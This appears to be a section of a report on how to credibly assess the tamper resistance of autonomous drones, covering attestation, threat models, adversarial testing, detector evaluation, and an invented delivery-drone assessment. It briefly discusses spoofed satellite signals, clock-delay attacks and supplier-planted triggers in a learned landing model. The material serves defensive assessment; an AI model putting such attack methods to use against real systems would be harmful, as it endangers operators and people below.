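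Neither method checks how the software behaves. A program's hash stays the same when an attacker learns of a flaw in it. If the attacker exploits the flaw in flight to change the target position in memory, the start-up record still matches. Measuring the programs again during the flight might not reveal the change either, because the attacker has altered data rather than code. Similarly, a learned model's hash identifies the file that holds its weights but doesn't show whether the model will misread a road sign.

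An older version with a known flaw can also pass if its signature is valid, so manufacturers need a way to reject outdated versions. Attestation helps because an operator can refuse to launch any drone whose record differs from that of the tested version. The operator must then update the expected record with each approved release.

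## What would a credible assessment of an autonomous system require?

Remote attestation can show that a drone started with approved software, but someone still has to decide whether to approve that software and the machine that runs it. The main proposals for autonomous systems each help with part of that decision, but none appears to combine a complete method for judging tamper resistance with a trial on a whole system.

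### What existing proposals ask for

The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began with the problem of specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote its research roadmap after a workshop in September 2021. They point out that existing standards assume engineers fix the requirements, build the system and finish testing it before it enters service. They conclude that none of the aviation standards they list covers the learning systems being developed for drones. They call for certification that continues while a system is in use, systematic adversarial testing, and audits by independent third parties. These are research goals, and the roadmap doesn't include a procedure that an assessor could apply to a drone.

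The final report from the programme's security group at Lancaster and Cranfield universities (TAS-S, 2024) describes work on several parts of the problem. One team built a detector for false satellite signals, which compares the satellite position with an estimate from cameras and motion sensors, and tested it on KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car. The group also built a drone that scans the ground for safe landing sites, based on slope and roughness, and tested it in outdoor flights. Both could make a drone harder to misuse, but separate tests do not show how a complete drone would respond if someone falsified its position during a delivery.

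Three members of that group, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, propose a score for defences against adversarial examples. They rate each defence from 0 to 1 on its speed of response (R), adaptability to new attacks (A), ease of interpretation (I) and efficiency (E), then calculate

score = 5 × (R + A + I + E) / 4

and round the result to the nearest half. They scored 30 published defences using the results in the original papers and their own expert judgement, without testing the defences on a vehicle or drone. One defence received a 5, which under this formula requires full marks on all four criteria, including "robust to unseen attacks". No published experiment can establish that in general.

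In *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues trace where an attacker could get in, from sensors and internal networks to cloud services and other vehicles. One of their examples is keyless car entry, where thieves can relay the radio signals between a car and a distant key without decrypting them. An assessor who checked only the encryption would miss this attack. The paper, from a 2025 design conference, does not propose a way to assess a system. In the earlier *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023), Hamad and Steinhorst criticise risk assessments that ignore what a machine is doing at the time. False satellite signals, for example, are much more dangerous to a car on a motorway than to one in a car park.

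A security assurance case organises the evidence into a written argument that divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each. For example, the claim "Nobody can install unapproved software on this drone" might depend on the claims that the start-up program checks signatures and that the signing key is secret. Manufacturers that follow ISO/SAE 21434 must write a cybersecurity case for their vehicles, but they rarely publish these cases, so outsiders cannot easily judge how good they are.

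A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, the equivalent document for accidents, had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A security case could suffer from the same bias. One precaution is to write down what result would refute each claim, and then have someone look for that result.

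In *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment listed 16 attacks on Tor, a tracked military vehicle with self-driving software. They ran five of them on the real vehicle after trying them in a simulator. They aimed to collect data for a detector rather than to certify the vehicle, but their results are useful for designing an assessment.

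### What the assessor should define first

Existing work supports some of the requirements for a credible assessment. Others are inferences from the evidence on detectors, attack tests and certification. The table separates the two.

| Subject | Stated in existing work | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What must not be altered | TAS-S calls for precise specifications of behaviour | Claims should cover timing and physical results as well as data |
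| Attacker's budget | Common Criteria scores the time, skill and equipment an attack needs | The budget should apply to the whole system |
| Entry points | Hamad and colleagues and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues map them, including those in training | The result should name every entry point left untested |
| Attack testing | Abeywickrama and colleagues call for adversarial testing, and Nasr and colleagues for adaptive attackers | Testers should report all their effort, including failed attempts |
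| Unseen attack families | Kus and colleagues propose held-out-family tests for detectors, and Zaro recommends a fixed false-positive rate | System assessments should include both and report the worst family |
| Consequences | Hamad and Steinhorst want risk ratings to depend on operating conditions | Assessors should measure the harm from attacks that raise no alarm |
| Independence | Abeywickrama and colleagues call for independent audits | The developer should not choose the attacks |
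| Updates | Abeywickrama and colleagues call for certification during use | Each release should trigger new tests of the whole system |

The claim that a drone resists tampering is too vague to test. It would be better to make a claim about the result of an attack, for example that no attacker can make two sensor clocks differ by more than 5 milliseconds without the drone landing. The claim that the drone rejects altered messages is also testable, but it leaves out attacks that alter no message. For example, many machines synchronize their clocks by exchanging messages that contain the time. Hamad and Steinhorst describe an attack that only delays some of these messages, so their contents remain genuine but the receiving clock ends up wrong. In Tor, according to Kaasen and colleagues, a wrong clock in one sensor could make the driving software misinterpret its surroundings.

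The threat model needs a budget for the attacker, like the 15 minutes in a safe's rating, and should also state where the attacker starts. Kaasen and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled one component inside the vehicle, since someone could compromise a supplier's part before a mission. Whether a test starts outside or inside the machine determines whether it mainly measures how hard the machine is to enter or how well it contains an intruder.

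The list of entry points has to extend well beyond the machine. An assessor who examined only the cars would not have found the flaw behind a data breach at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software subsidiary. Hamad and colleagues recount how a debugging feature on a web service let outsiders download a copy of the program's memory. The copy contained keys to cloud storage holding 9.5 terabytes of vehicle data, including people's locations. The breach affected about 800,000 customers and became public in late 2024 because a whistleblower reported it.

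For a drone, the list would cover sensors, radio messages, maintenance connectors, suppliers' parts, firmware (the software built into its components), update servers, training data and the learned model. If an assessor cannot afford to test all of them, the assessor should name the untested ones in the results so that a buyer does not assume they are secure.

### How the assessor should test it

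Testers need freedom to adapt because many defences that withstood fixed attacks later failed against people who studied them. A report of "no successful attack" means little unless it describes the testers' effort, which could be one person's work over two days or ten specialists' work over six months. Testers should report their hours, skills, equipment, computing power and access to design information, along with the number of attempts they made and the ideas they did not have time to try.

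If the manufacturer relies on an intrusion detector, the assessor should leave each attack family out of the training data in turn and report the lowest detection rate for the omitted families as well as the average. The acceptable false-positive rate should depend on what the machine does when the alarm goes off. If a drone lands whenever its detector raises an alarm, and the detector makes one decision a second, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would cause an average of 3.6 unnecessary landings per flight hour.

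An operator who accepts one unnecessary landing in 100 flight hours needs a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 360,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 hours of normal flight without a false alarm, in varied weather and on varied routes. This follows from the same rule that gives an upper limit from failed attacks. The assessor should then measure the detection rate for the held-out attack families at the threshold used in those flights, because it may be far lower than in published results.

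Attack recordings for such tests are scarce. Hamad and Steinhorst explain that exploiting real flaws in a working machine is difficult, expensive and sometimes restricted by law or confidentiality. They suggest detailed simulations, but add that validating the resulting data is a considerable problem.

The experiments on Tor show why some tests should also take place on the real machine. Kaasen and colleagues sent fake messages that reported no power from the generator. In the simulator, the generator restarted after the attack but got stuck in its warm-up phase. On the vehicle, it kept restarting and shutting down until the researchers ended the attack to avoid damaging it.

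They also suspected that forcing the brakes on might make the motors strain against them. This did not happen in the vehicle test, because the control software ignored driving commands while the brakes were on. However, the same kind of attack could release the brakes and let the vehicle move out of control.

Measurements also show how large an attack must be to do harm. When Kaasen and colleagues flooded Tor's radio link with 1 megabyte of data a second, the video delay rose to only about 8 milliseconds. At 18 megabytes a second, the delay reached 1,700 milliseconds and the connection failed. Missing the smaller flood would have done little harm in this case, but missing the larger one could leave an operator without video or control. Assessors should therefore measure the effect of each undetected attack in the operating conditions where it would be most dangerous. Where a real test could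 injure someone or destroy the machine, they will have to rely on simulation and disclose this in their report.

### Who should assess it, and how often?

A developer who chooses the attacks will tend to choose those the design anticipates. An outside assessor has different blind spots and less reason to stop looking. The assessment is less independent if the manufacturer can hire several laboratories and publish only the best result, so every commissioned assessment should go on record.

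A credible assessment also requires one assessor with authority over the whole system. Hamad and colleagues describe self-driving taxi services that involve a vehicle manufacturer, a supplier of driving software, and separate operators for the booking platform and other services. They found that unclear responsibilities make thorough risk assessment harder. Each company could pass its own assessment while nobody tests the connections between their systems.

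Updates raise a similar problem. According to Hamad and Steinhorst, a self-driving vehicle may contain 70 to 100 control units and more than 100 million lines of code from many companies. Testing only the changed part may not be enough, because other parts can depend on it in ways that nobody recorded. Shaw describes an engineer at a computer chip factory who changed some data that his program collected for its own use. Other teams complained because their programs had come to rely on that data. After an update to a drone's camera software, an assessor should also repeat the navigation and landing tests.

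### An illustration: a delivery drone

The drone and all the results in this example are invented. In the threat model, two skilled attackers have 30 days, €20,000 and five drones to take apart, but no help from the company's staff. The assessor accepts at most one false alarm in 100 flight hours.

| Claim | Attacker's access | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone obeys only its operator's commands | Within radio range | A proof about the code that checks messages, and 30 days of failed forgery attempts | Someone could steal the key from the operator's server |
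| False satellite signals cannot move it more than 20 m off its route | Within radio range | A calculated limit of 19 m, and a largest error of 16 m in 80 flights | The limit does not hold in fog |
| It starts only approved software | One night with the drone | Testers took five drones apart and could not start altered software | The chip may have an unknown flaw |
| It rejects unsigned and outdated updates | Control of its internet connection | The drone rejected all 500 test updates | Someone could steal the signing key |
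| A supplier cannot plant a hidden trigger in the landing model | 1% of the training images | The manufacturer's checks found all 20 planted triggers | The checks could still miss up to 14% of similar triggers, and more of other kinds |
| A printed pattern cannot make it land on a person | The ground below | One pattern worked in 9 of 40 flights over a dummy | None: the claim is false |
| Its detector catches at least half the attacks from any unseen family | Control of the camera unit | Detection ranged from 35% to 96% across six held-out families | None: the claim is false |

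The 19 m limit comes from a calculation. The drone compares its satellite position with a second estimate from its camera and motion sensors, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 10 m. If the second estimate is always within 5 m of the true position, the satellite position can be wrong by at most 10 + 5 = 15 m without raising an alarm. If the drone takes one second to switch to the second estimate and can drift at most 4 m in that time, it ends up no more than 15 + 4 = 19 m off its route.

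This holds for any sequence of false satellite signals, including a slow drift designed to avoid detection, provided the drone otherwise keeps exactly to its route. But in fog, the camera estimate might be wrong by 30 m. The limit would then be 10 + 30 + 4 = 44 m, so the manufacturer would have to forbid flights in fog or add another sensor.

The two false claims call for different changes. The manufacturer could add a laser scanner that stops the drone from landing on anything that is not flat ground. The testers would then need to attack the drone again, knowing about the scanner. For the detector's failure, a safer change would be to isolate the camera unit so that an attacker who controls it cannot send flight commands, whether or not the detector notices. Retraining the detector on the family with the 35% detection rate would not solve the problem of detecting unseen families, because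 that family would no longer be unseen.

### Can anyone afford it?

Two testers working for 30 days at €1,000 a day each would cost €60,000, excluding equipment and test flights. That is €60 per drone if the manufacturer sells 1,000, but €6,000 if it sells ten. A strict scheme could therefore favour large companies.

Shaw argues that engineers should decide how much confidence each important property needs, and that the standard should rise with the consequences of failure and the degree of automation. By that reasoning, a light drone over farmland needs less testing than a heavy one over city streets. Manufacturers can also reduce testing by removing features that a system does not strictly need, as Hamad and colleagues advise. For example, a drone without a maintenance connector needs no tests of one. Even with these measures, a small company may be unable to support a strong claim, and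 should then make a narrower one.

### Should the test methods be secret?

If the assessor publishes every attack in advance, manufacturers can prepare for those attacks alone. This would invalidate a held-out-family test, because a developer could add the family to the training data. But if the assessor keeps everything secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a test was demanding, and two laboratories may reach different results for no good reason.

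A reasonable compromise is to publish the threat model, the scoring rules and the testers' effort before or with the result, and keep the attacks private. The assessor could release the attacks after the manufacturer has had time to fix the flaws, and use new ones in the next round. Buyers would still have to trust the assessor until the release, and a leak could help attackers, as well as manufacturers who want an easy pass.

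### What about attacks the testers never consider?

CARIAD had worked with a security company on training its developers, but the exposed memory copy remained. Hamad and colleagues say such a mistake looks trivial only after someone has found it. They also warn that a lack of known incidents does not show that a system is secure.

If two teams test a system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose team A finds ten flaws and team B finds eight, including four of team A's. Team B has found 40% of team A's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about six remain. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so the true number is probably higher.

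Testers can also examine what happens after a successful break-in. If they start with control of a drone's camera unit, as Kaasen and colleagues did with a component of Tor, they do not need to know how a future attacker will gain that control. They can then check whether the rest of the drone contains the damage. But they still have to choose which components to start from, and may overlook one.

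### Why not combine everything into one score?

A single average score can hide a serious weakness. Under the formula of Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, a defence with no adaptability to new attacks and full marks on the other three criteria scores 3.75 before rounding, while one with half marks on all four scores 2.5. The first defence looks much better, even though an attacker with a new method might defeat it easily.

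Averaging attack-potential scores can also hide an easy attack. Suppose the easiest radio attack on drone A scores 25 and the easiest attack through its casing scores 4, while both score 14 on drone B. Drone A has the higher average, 14.5 against 14, but an attacker who can reach its casing needs very little skill or time.

Using the lowest score instead would favour drone B, which makes sense if both attacks cause the same harm. But if the casing attack gives control of one stolen drone and the radio attack gives control of hundreds in flight, an operator could reasonably prefer drone A. Multiplying probabilities does not work either, because nobody has reliable probabilities for attacks that an opponent chooses, and one successful attack may make another easier.

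Assessors also have no agreed way to weigh different kinds of evidence, so they cannot calculate how many days of failed attacks provide as much assurance as a proof. Shaw observes that software engineers have never developed a systematic understanding of the relative merits of their assurance methods.

An assessor can still reach a yes-or-no decision by setting a minimum for each claim and refusing approval if any essential claim fails. The assessor would refuse the invented drone because of the landing pattern, however well it did on the other claims. Setting the minimums separately lets people see where they disagree, as they will.

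### How can anyone assess a system that keeps changing?

For ordinary updates, the manufacturer can automatically run every earlier attack against each new release, while human testers concentrate on the changed parts and look for new attacks at fixed intervals. Comparing the old and new code line by line is not enough. Abeywickrama and colleagues make a similar point about specifications, arguing that engineers need to compare what two versions mean and how the changes affect the whole system.

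Some machines will not receive the updates the assessor approved. Hamad and Steinhorst note that many simple devices cannot install updates over a network, and that the WannaCry attack exploited a flaw that already had a patch. The approval should therefore expire if a drone is still running an old version after a set date.

A drone that learns during flight is harder to assess because its behaviour can change without a new release. The manufacturer could switch off learning in service and treat each retrained model as an update. If the drone has to keep learning, a separate program that does not learn could enforce fixed limits on its speed, height and permitted area. The assessor could then test or prove, once for each version of that program, that it enforces the limits. The limits would not prevent every harmful action, since a drone can drop a parcel on someone while staying within them.
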